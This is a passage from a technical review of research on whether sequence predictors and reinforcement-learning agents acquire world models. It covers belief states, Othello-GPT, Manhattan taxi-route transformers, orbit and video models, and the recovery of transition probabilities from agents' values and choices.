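and the chance of sun on the next day is

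0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The next report will therefore be "sunny" with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

A belief state is the set of probabilities of the hidden states given the history, here 0.74 for sun and 0.26 for rain. It summarises everything in the history that helps predict the future. A perfect predictor has to encode 0.74 or an equivalent, such as 0.644 or the log-odds of sun, but the loss is the same whichever form it uses.

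| Reports so far | Chance of sun on the next day |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Sunny | 0.74 |
| Sunny, sunny | 0.84 |
| Sunny, rainy | 0.43 |
| Rainy, sunny | 0.57 |

The last two histories contain the same reports in a different order, so a network that only counted reports couldn't predict perfectly.

Sometimes a difference between histories affects only later predictions. Consider a sequence built from groups of three bits, where the first two are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But a recurrent network, which carries forward only a summary of earlier inputs, must still store the first bit to predict the third. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can access earlier tokens, so it is less clear what it has to store at each step.

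### Belief states in trained transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers. One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the current hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can plot as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal.

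The researchers trained a transformer to predict the tokens, then fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

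The group also trained a transformer on the three-bit process, which has 36 distinct belief states. The transformer's layers represented all of these states well only when taken together. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information that was useless for predicting the next token.

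A model can fit its data perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that does this on the three-bit task. The linear form must therefore come from training. The processes they studied had only three to five hidden states, but an ideal observer's beliefs about natural language would have far more dimensions than a model has activations, so a language model could represent them only in compressed form. The experiments also didn't test whether the transformers use the beliefs they represent to make predictions.

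### What next-token probabilities fix

A language model ends in the same softmax as a classifier, with tokens as the classes, so the classifier theorem applies. The limit of K − 1 directions is much less restrictive here because modern vocabularies have more than 50,000 tokens, while the largest GPT-2 model has only 1,600 units in its last layer.

Marconato and colleagues use this to explain a familiar pattern in language models: the direction from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the direction from "lucky" to "luckiest". They prove that the directions are parallel, within the part of the layer that affects the output, exactly when

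log [p(easy) / p(easiest)] = β × log [p(lucky) / p(luckiest)]

for every preceding text, with the same non-zero β each time. If β = 1, a text that makes "easiest" four times as likely as "easy" must also make "luckiest" four times as likely as "lucky". The pattern depends only on the probabilities, so either all models with the same probabilities have it or none do. Under further conditions, the same holds for whether a linear probe can read the answer to a question such as "Is the text written in English?" from the activations.

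These results assume that the models' probabilities match exactly. In practice, a model may be too narrow to represent the true probabilities, and a softmax can't assign zero probability to texts that never occur. Probabilities that nearly match guarantee little about the representations. With 50,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most 0.00002, so the factor in the bound by Nielsen and colleagues is at least 23 million, compared with 190,000 for 1,000 classes. For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues prove near-identifiability up to rigid transformations such as rotations.

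The part of the last layer that doesn't affect token probabilities can still matter in models that reason by feeding their activations back in as the next input, without choosing a token. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that this part is unconstrained and can drift, so accurate token predictions don't guarantee that such reasoning will work.

### Othello-GPT

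In a board game, the position determines which moves are legal, so a perfect predictor of legal moves has to track the position. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested this with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to continue lists of Othello moves without being given the board or the rules. Probes could read the contents of the squares from its activations, and nonlinear probes did so better than linear ones. Editing the represented board also changed the model's moves in some situations, which is evidence that the model used this representation.

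The earlier probes classified pieces as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model represents the board linearly after all if each square is labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. A piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two to work out the colour. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

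Othello-GPT's top choice of move is legal more than 99% of the time, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). On its own, this is weak evidence that the model tracks the board, since a collection of local rules might do nearly as well. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

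### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies continuations that are possible after only one of them. A model that relied on local rules could produce legal moves and still fail either test.

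Transformers were trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route listed its origin and destination before the turns. Some models were trained on shortest routes, some on slightly varied shortest routes and some on random walks. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later examined the activations of the same models.

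| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Share of distinguishing continuations recognised | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

The first three columns of results come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last comes from Beckmann and colleagues. The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no model was perfect.

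The model trained on shortest routes usually found the shortest route between two new points. But when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, only 6% of its routes stayed valid, compared with 99% when they replaced none. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns. However, when they tried to draw the map implied by its routes, the result included streets running in impossible directions, and they concluded that even this model had not recovered the true map.

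These failures are consistent with the theory. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model must have recovered the whole system if it allows exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history, but a model that is almost right has no such guarantee. Shortest routes, unlike random walks, also never include a wrong turn, so a model trained on them can predict them perfectly and still behave arbitrarily after a detour.

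Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model does have an accurate internal map. To test whether the model uses it, they edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct final turn more than half the time. They also inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which other intersection's representation grew the most. For 77% of streets, it was the correct next one.

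The model's errors come from how it stores the map. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. On long routes far from the destination, which are rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens and the signal for another intersection can override it. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. In all 146 pairs they inspected, they could decode the correct shared intersection at the end of both histories, so the failed compression tests were also not due to the model losing its place at the start.

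The original conclusion was therefore too strong for the random-walk model, but it is much better supported for the models trained on shortest routes, whose activations rarely identified the intersection reliably. Those activations did contain some information about the direction to the destination, which may be most of what the models need on an ordinary route. All these models were trained on next-token prediction, so the difference in their maps comes mainly from the routes in their training data.

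### From orbits to laws

A model that accurately predicts a planet's path might not represent what causes that path. To test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the squared distance. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, but it found the correct law every time for a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

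Part of what this test measures can't be determined from orbits. In the simulations, planets don't pull on one another, and a planet's own mass almost cancels out of its motion. A light planet and a heavy one can therefore follow nearly the same orbit, even though the force on the heavy one is much greater. This can't fully explain the results, because some of the recovered formulas didn't depend on distance at all.

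A broader version of the test, called an inductive bias probe, fine-tunes a model on many small made-up tasks. In Othello, each task assigns a random 0 or 1 to every board position. After fine-tuning, a model that organises games by position should give the same answer to two move lists that lead to the same board, and often different answers to lists that lead to different boards. A model with only local rules would group games differently.

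Pretraining on Othello games didn't help the transformer here. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretrained models tended to treat different boards as the same when they allowed the same next moves. The probe measures what a model learns easily from a few examples, so a model can score poorly even when its activations contain the whole board. The random-walk taxi model also represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, but can still tell them apart.

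In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits partly to how the model received positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and even neighbouring bins started with unrelated random representations. After training, a linear map from these representations explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate distances or forces well.

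They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A short calculation explains the first row. For a small time step Δt, the next position is approximately

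rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which in these simulations is the same as the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained the ellipses. This method predicted more accurately, because it was less sensitive to noise.

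Liu and colleagues credit only the Newtonian network with finding the mechanism. But an ellipse and a position on it also determine the force in their simulations, so both networks may carry equivalent information in different forms. Both had the same prediction target, and the context length determined which form was easy to read.

### Physics in video

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen. For a while, the frames look the same as they would without a ball, but a perfect video predictor has to store information about the ball because it may come out on the other side. In principle, predicting pixels requires at least as much memory as predicting representations, since the correct probabilities for the pixels determine the probabilities for any representation computed from those pixels.

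In practice, a pixel loss gives the ball little weight. A ball 20 pixels across covers less than 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel frame, so leaving the ball out may increase the loss less than small errors in the background leaves. V-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture for video, doesn't have to predict the leaves. This makes training more likely to find a representation that includes the ball, even though V-JEPA's objective doesn't require the representation to contain more information.

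In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants. They showed the model pairs of similar videos, one of which contained an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual representations throughout each video, and counted a success when this distance was larger for the impossible video.

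V-JEPA was right for 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two large language models that accept video. VideoMAEv2 and V-JEPA were trained on different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction target. V-JEPA did well on tests of object permanence, but did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or solidity.

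More recent results suggest that prediction error is a poor measure of physical surprise. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested the later model V-JEPA 2 on videos of a simulated ball falling toward either a solid platform, where it can only stop, or an opening, where it can only keep falling. For each setup, they showed the model both the possible and the impossible outcome. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform, so the error depended on the ball's motion and not on whether that motion was physically possible. When the researchers classified every video with an error above a fixed threshold as impossible, they misclassified about 69% of the possible videos.

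Other changes to the videos also affected the error in misleading ways. Repeating a single frame often raised it, although nothing was moving, and changing the colours throughout a clip lowered it. The representations still contained some physical information. On IntPhys2, a harder benchmark, linear probes distinguished possible from impossible events 58% of the time with V-JEPA 2 and 49% with a pixel-predicting model. Linear probes on V-JEPA 2 identified changes in the video's appearance with 98% accuracy.

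Some researchers use V-JEPA 2's error to improve video generators. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a system that uses this error to score how physically plausible a generated video is. If Hristov and colleagues are right, a video may score well partly because its motion or colours are familiar.

Generators do need some correction. *LaWM* (2026) cites benchmarks, based on real experiments, on which generated videos often violate basic mechanics. It builds a physical law into the model, which infers the energy and forces in each scene and uses them to compute the next state. As with the taxi model, however, a generator that produces a physically impossible output may still have the relevant information and fail to use it correctly.

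### What text alone leaves open

The weather reports show one limit of learning from text. Suppose a second town has the same weather patterns, but its reports are wrong 80% of the time instead of right. Its reports have the same statistics, because swapping the names of the hidden states turns one town into the other. Even perfect prediction of the reports therefore can't determine which town they come from, no matter how many reports there are. Checking a single report against the actual weather would make the answer much clearer.

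Text can still determine a lot about how things relate to one another. The random-walk taxi model received only intersection names and compass directions. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a linear map from its representations to latitude and longitude on 80% of the intersections, and the linear map predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.988. The model had learned the city's layout from token sequences, but the researchers had to supply real coordinates to connect that layout to places on Earth.

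In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ask whether a system could learn even the relations between meanings from text alone. They consider texts with assertions, passages that give indirect clues to meaning, such as a line in a computer program that checks that 2 + 3 equals 5. If a language satisfies a strong condition called semantic transparency, assertions are enough for a system to build representations that preserve relations such as having the same meaning.

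This can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. For example, x + 3 equals 5 if x is 2 but not if x is 7, and checking any finite number of contexts may not establish whether two expressions always agree. Merrill and colleagues prove that for some classes of such languages, no algorithm can build the required representations for every language in the class.

Words such as "here" and "she" also refer to different things in different contexts, so the result seems relevant to natural language. But it concerns exact success across a whole class of languages. A model could still learn most of the relations in one particular language, and the theorem doesn't estimate how many it would get wrong.

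## What rewards imply about an agent's model of its environment

A network that predicts text or video learns directly from what comes next. A reward is only a number, and an agent may be able to earn it while knowing very little about how its environment works. How much the agent has to know depends largely on how many different goals it can pursue.

### States, actions and values

For a robot in a maze, the state s is the square it occupies, and the action a is a step north, south, east or west. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In a deterministic maze, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. On a slippery floor, a step north might succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the robot where it was. A world model here is an approximation of all the transition probabilities.

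V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s under the robot's policy. The value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation relates each value to the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states. Many agents are model-free, meaning they learn Q from experience without storing transition probabilities.

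*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze to show what such values leave out. Suppose the maze is deterministic, reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. For a robot that always takes the shortest route, a step into the exit has a value of 1, a step to a square one move from the exit has a value of 0.9, and a step to a square two moves away has a value of 0.81. If we know only that a step has a value of 0.81, we can work out that it leads to a square two moves from the exit. But if there are five such squares, we can't tell which one the robot will land on.

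### Value equivalence

Two models of a maze can disagree about where a step leads and still imply the same values. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives the same results under both for a given set of policies and value functions. An agent that plans using only those policies and functions can use either model.

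Grimm and colleagues consider this freedom useful because a value-equivalent model can ignore aspects of the environment that are unrelated to the task (*Proper Value Equivalence*, 2021). If the maze's walls change colour at random, an ordinary model has to predict the colours, but a value-equivalent one doesn't. This matters most when a model is too small to describe everything. They prove that training such a model to predict transitions as accurately as possible can fail to find a value-equivalent model of the same size, even when one exists. They regard MuZero, which plans with a learned model in games such as chess and Go, as an example of their principle.

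The set of possible models shrinks as we add policies and value functions. A maze with 68 squares and four actions has 272 combinations of square and action. Each combination has 68 transition probabilities, of which 67 are free because they must sum to one, for a total of 18,224 free probabilities. If the policies cover every action, each new value function adds at most one new equation per combination. With enough independent value functions, only the true model remains.

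### Two goals and three squares

Letcher and colleagues ask when an agent's own values supply enough equations. An agent trained on several goals has a separate set of values for each goal g. Let

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

be the value of arriving in state s′ when pursuing goal g. If we arrange these numbers in a matrix with one row per goal and one column per state, the Bellman equation becomes

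MP(s, a) = Q(s, a)

where P(s, a) lists the unknown probabilities of the next states and Q(s, a) lists the action's values, one per goal. Anyone who has the agent's values, policies and reward functions can calculate everything here except P. The rank of M is the number of independent equations. When it is lower than the number of states, these equations alone leave some combinations of probabilities undetermined, much as a classifier's labels leave part of its last layer free.

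Suppose an action can lead to squares A, B or C, each one move from the other two, and γ is still 0.9. Goal 1 is to reach A, so its row of M is (1, 0.9, 0.9). If the action's value for this goal is 0.9, then

p_A + 0.9p_B + 0.9p_C = 0.9

Since the probabilities sum to one, the left side equals 0.9 + 0.1p_A, so p_A must be 0. The action never leads to A, but it could lead to B, to C or to either at random.

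Goal 2 is to reach B, so its row is (0.9, 1, 0.9). If the action's value for this goal is 1, then 0.9 + 0.1p_B = 1, so p_B = 1 and the action always leads to B. Two goals are enough to find the three unknowns because the probabilities must sum to one, which gives the third equation.

The same calculation works when the outcome is random. Values of 0.93 and 0.95 would give p_A = 0.3 and p_B = 0.5, which leaves 0.2 for C. But an error of 0.01 in a value changes a probability by 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the entries of M would differ by only 0.01, and the same error could change a probability from 0 to 1. Full rank therefore guarantees an accurate model only if the values are accurate enough.

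### How many goals are enough

In a deterministic environment, one goal can be enough to identify which state an action leads to. Suppose the goal's row of M is (1, 0.9, 0.81) for states A, B and C, and the action's value is 0.9. The action must then lead to B, the only state with that value. If outcomes can be random, the action might instead lead to A about 47% of the time and to C about 53% of the time, which gives the same average value.

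Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, a single goal determines every transition for almost all reward functions. The maze is an exception, because squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. Adding a small random amount to the reward on each square breaks these ties.

For random environments, the general theorem requires at least as many goals as states. Almost any such set of reward functions then gives M full rank. Fewer goals suffice if each action can lead to at most N states. If we know which states those are, N − 1 goals are enough for almost all reward functions, as in the example with three squares. If we don't, 2N − 1 are enough.

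Varying the discount factor or the policy can't generally replace additional goals. For example, an environment might have three rooms that the agent can never leave, which give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively at every step. One action always leads to the room with reward 1, and another leads to either of the other two with equal probability. Both actions have the same expected return for every discount factor, and the policy makes no difference once the agent is in a room, so expected returns can't distinguish the two actions. Letcher and colleagues prove that some environments have this kind of ambiguity whichever single reward function is used.

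### Extracting a model from values

To recover a model in practice, Letcher and colleagues use P-learning, which keeps the agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the Bellman equation holds. This reverses Q-learning, which adjusts the values until they satisfy the equation for the real environment.

When the values don't determine the model, the result depends on the starting guess. With only goal 1 in the example, a version of P-learning restricted to valid probabilities would move from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) to (0, 0.5, 0.5), but from (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) to (0, 0.3, 0.7). The split between B and C therefore reflects the choice of starting guess rather than the agent.

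The theory was tested in FourRooms, a small grid world with 68 open squares. After model-free agents were trained, a model was extracted from each agent's values, and routes to unseen goals were planned using only that model.

| Version of FourRooms | Effect of a move | Training goals | Return on unseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always goes in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
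| Windy | Goes in the chosen direction half the time, otherwise to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Deterministic, except that four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The deterministic version needed only one "goal", but its reward was far from sparse because it included a different random amount for every square. In the windy version, the extraction method used the prior information that a move could end only on the current square or one of its four neighbours. The theory requires four goals for these five possible outcomes. The small number of goals in the teleporting version is more surprising, since the general theorem would require 68. Most moves in that version are still deterministic, which probably makes them easier to recover.

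Letcher and colleagues also trained agents to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents had four goals, each a position for the fingertip, and received a reward only when the fingertip came close enough to the goal. The extracted model predicted the arm's motion accurately, with a normalised squared error of 0.00012, even though the agents' values had an error of 0.57. P-learning compares the agent's values with one another and not with the true values, so an error that affects them all in a similar way may have little effect on the extracted model.

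Policies trained inside the extracted model were nearly optimal for new fingertip positions, joint angles and even joint velocities, although no training reward depended on velocity. Velocity still affects the values because it helps determine where the fingertip goes next.

Some of this accuracy may not come from the agent. The extracted model was a network that initially predicted almost no change in the arm's state, which is a good guess for a short time step. Training also used hindsight experience replay, which relabels past attempts with goals the agent happened to reach, so the agent may have learned about more than four goals. But a model that had learned only that the arm barely moves would be useless for planning how to reach a velocity, so the transfer results are better evidence of what the agent learned than the low prediction error.

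In another task, where a car has to climb a hill, the models extracted from agents trained on position goals and agents trained on velocity goals were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. The shared errors might also come from the extraction method, which was the same for both.

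### Recovering probabilities from choices

Values are real numbers and can carry a lot of information, but a policy for one goal carries much less. In FourRooms, such a policy selects one of four actions on each of 68 squares, which takes at most 136 bits to specify, while the environment has 18,224 free transition probabilities. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent's choices can still determine these probabilities closely if the agent can pursue enough different goals.

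Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that an ideal agent would achieve 80% of the time.

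The extraction method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose we want to know the probability p that a step north on a slippery square succeeds. We ask the agent to return to the square and try the step ten times, and to achieve one of two outcomes:

- at most r of the ten steps succeed
- more than r of the ten steps succeed

The agent has to commit to one outcome with its first action. If p = 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 2 and on "at most r" when r is 3. We can find this switch by repeating the question with different values of r, and infer from it that p is around 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 might switch at r = 2 instead, because its chance of success would still be within the allowed margin.

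For deterministic agents in finite, fully observed environments where every state is reachable from every other, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.23 at depth 10, 0.069 at depth 100 and 0.007 at depth 10,000. Deeper goals tighten the bound because they allow more trials, which makes the switching point more precise. Rare transitions remain poorly determined. If p = 0.001, the bound at depth 100 is 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so the agent may not need to know whether the event can happen at all.

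Depth is essential to the result. Richens and colleagues also consider agents that care only about the state immediately after their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. To choose the better of two actions, it needs to know only which is more likely to succeed, not how likely either is.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle.

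Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to the finished agent, not to the method that produced it, although they conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents" and that this removes a key motivation for model-free training. Letcher and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents they had never trained to predict a transition.

### Imperfect agents and hidden states

The error bound goes to zero as depth increases, even for an agent that usually fails, but few agents may satisfy its assumption at great depth. If each sub-goal reduces an agent's chance of success by 1% compared with an ideal agent, its chance is 37% of the ideal after 100 sub-goals and less than 1% after 500. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the current state and goal. Unless such an agent is optimal,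 it will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal.

They therefore assess one transition at a time, using only goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition. An agent might know exactly what happens when it presses a checkout button but be completely wrong about the rest of the website. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, their error bound at depth 100 is 0.032, about half the earlier one. However, their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a known environment but can't certify a model of an unknown one.

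*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random and to agents that can't fully observe their state, provided that δ is below one half. It also shows that much simpler bets are enough when the agent is deterministic and fully observes its state. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, rather than considering a bet like "at most three successes in ten", which covers 176 different sequences of successes and failures. If p = 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices imply that p is between 0.276 and 0.318.

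With the extension to hidden states, the theorem applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. We can still recover the transition probabilities from its choices. Cifuentes explains that the best strategy for these bets is to choose the right first action and then move at random. Since the agent has unlimited time, it will eventually attempt the relevant transition often enough, though it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed.

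This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden environment. Cifuentes also suggests that the theorem might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly, since moving at random would no longer be the best strategy.

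### From a recoverable model to one the agent uses

All these methods show that someone outside the agent can compute transition probabilities from its values or choices. They don't show that the agent contains a representation of those probabilities or consults one when it acts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it.

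Suppose a programmer knows that the step north succeeds with probability 0.3 and writes a lookup table of the correct first action for each bet about ten attempts. A program that follows this table makes the same choices as a perfect agent, and we can recover a probability of about 0.3 from the point where its choices switch, but no part of the program predicts where a step will lead.

A table that covered every goal would be enormous, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. A trained network of limited size that handled every goal would probably have to compute its answers from something more compact, and transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is a reasonable argument for expecting a world model inside a very general agent, but it relies on the network's limited capacity, which is not an assumption of the theorem.

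The Reacher results have a similar gap. Letcher and colleagues describe the transfer to velocity goals as a hidden capability of the agent, but they extracted the model themselves and ran a separate planning algorithm inside it. The agent's values contained enough information to work out how to reach a given velocity, but the experiment didn't show that the agent could do so itself.

An agent may also know more than we can infer from its choices. If it has an accurate world model but plans badly, the model recovered from its choices would be poor, even though a probe could find the accurate one in its activations. Richens and colleagues show that if we assume the agent's choices are nearly optimal given its beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. We can't tell from the choices alone whether this assumption holds.

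Researchers can edit a representation to test whether an agent uses it, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi model. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds sensibly to such changes must already have a causal model of its environment. This is less of a problem for an experiment, in which the agent may or may not respond sensibly, than for a proof that assumes it does.

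## What agents trained on sparse rewards learn in experiments

The theorems about extracting world models apply to agents that already do well on many goals. An agent that gets a single reward at the end of each episode may never become that good, or it may find a way to earn the reward without keeping track of its environment. To tell these outcomes apart, we need to know the best achievable reward and the true state at every step. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) introduces small tasks designed to make both easy to compute.

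### Steering a machine with a hidden state

Each task uses a finite automaton, an imaginary machine with a few possible states. At each step the machine reads a symbol, which together with the current state determines the next state. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is "even" or "odd" depending on how many 1s the machine has read so far. The agent picks about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It sees every symbol but never the state. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state, which for parity is "even", and no reward otherwise.

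Suppose the symbols so far are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the agent picks the last one. The number of 1s is odd, so it should pick another 1. An agent that tracks the parity always wins when it has the last move and wins half the time when the last symbol is random. Its success rate is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

which is the best possible. Random play wins half of all episodes, or 67% of the maximum. An agent can reach the maximum only if it knows the parity whenever it has the last move, so a perfect fit does require the state here.

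Allchin's agents are small recurrent networks with about 63,000 parameters. When trained with the true state as a label, the same architecture learned to identify the state perfectly, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain a failure to learn the state from rewards.

The table compares A2C, a simple policy gradient method, with PPO, a stronger one that reuses each batch of episodes for several limited updates. In the second task, the symbols form a binary number, and the state is its remainder after division by 3. Rewards are fractions of the best achievable reward. The probe gap is a linear probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

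| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Remainder: reward | Remainder: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| With an added loss for predicting the true state | – | 0.28 | – | 0.36 |

Agents trained with A2C performed at the level of random play, and no state could be read from them. Five times as much training raised their scores on the remainder task to 0.95 and 0.34 but made no difference on parity. PPO did better on both tasks, and on the remainder task it recovered nearly as much of the state as training with state labels did. The share it recovered fell as the number of states grew, from 0.99 for division by 3 to about half for division by 5 and 0.31 for division by 11, where PPO earned 46% of the best achievable reward.

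### Why some states are hard to learn from reward

The difficulty depends more on whether later symbols can erase the effect of earlier ones than on the number of states, since parity has only two. In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Parity is an example, because a 1 swaps the two states and a 0 leaves them unchanged, so every past symbol continues to matter. In a machine that records only the last symbol, each new symbol erases the effect of those before it, so an agent can control the machine without remembering anything older.

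Allchin trained PPO agents on 153 new random automata with three to seven states, and counted a failure when the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. The probe failed for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others. Allchin chose this mix deliberately, and the permutation automata that looked hardest in advance are only about 1% of suitable random automata. Agents also failed to learn the state of a barcode-checking automaton, which has the permutation structure. All seven automata that Allchin extracted from records of real business and hospital processes lack that structure and were learnable.

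The permutation structure may make learning harder because it hides the effect of early actions on the reward. If the agent picks a 1 early in a parity episode and even one later symbol is random, the final count is equally likely to be even or odd, so the reward carries no information about that choice. If ten symbols remain, the chance that the agent picks all of them, so that none is random, is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Allchin proves a general bound of this kind, but only for agents that don't yet react to later symbols, and presents it as a possible mechanism rather than a proof that learning must fail.

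Agents rarely earned a high reward without representing the state. Among the 106 automata on which the probe failed, the median reward was 48% of the maximum, and only two had rewards of at least 85%. Most of these failures are therefore cases where training didn't find a good solution, not cases where agents could earn a high reward without representing the state. In one task, where the sequence had to end in 1000, agents did represent the state, with a probe gap of 0.62, but earned only 41% of the achievable reward.

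### Auxiliary losses

A common remedy for rare rewards is an auxiliary loss, which gives the network something else to learn at every step:

total loss = reward loss + λ × prediction loss

The two losses share an encoder, so the prediction task can shape the representation even in episodes without a reward. The number λ sets the weight of the prediction loss.

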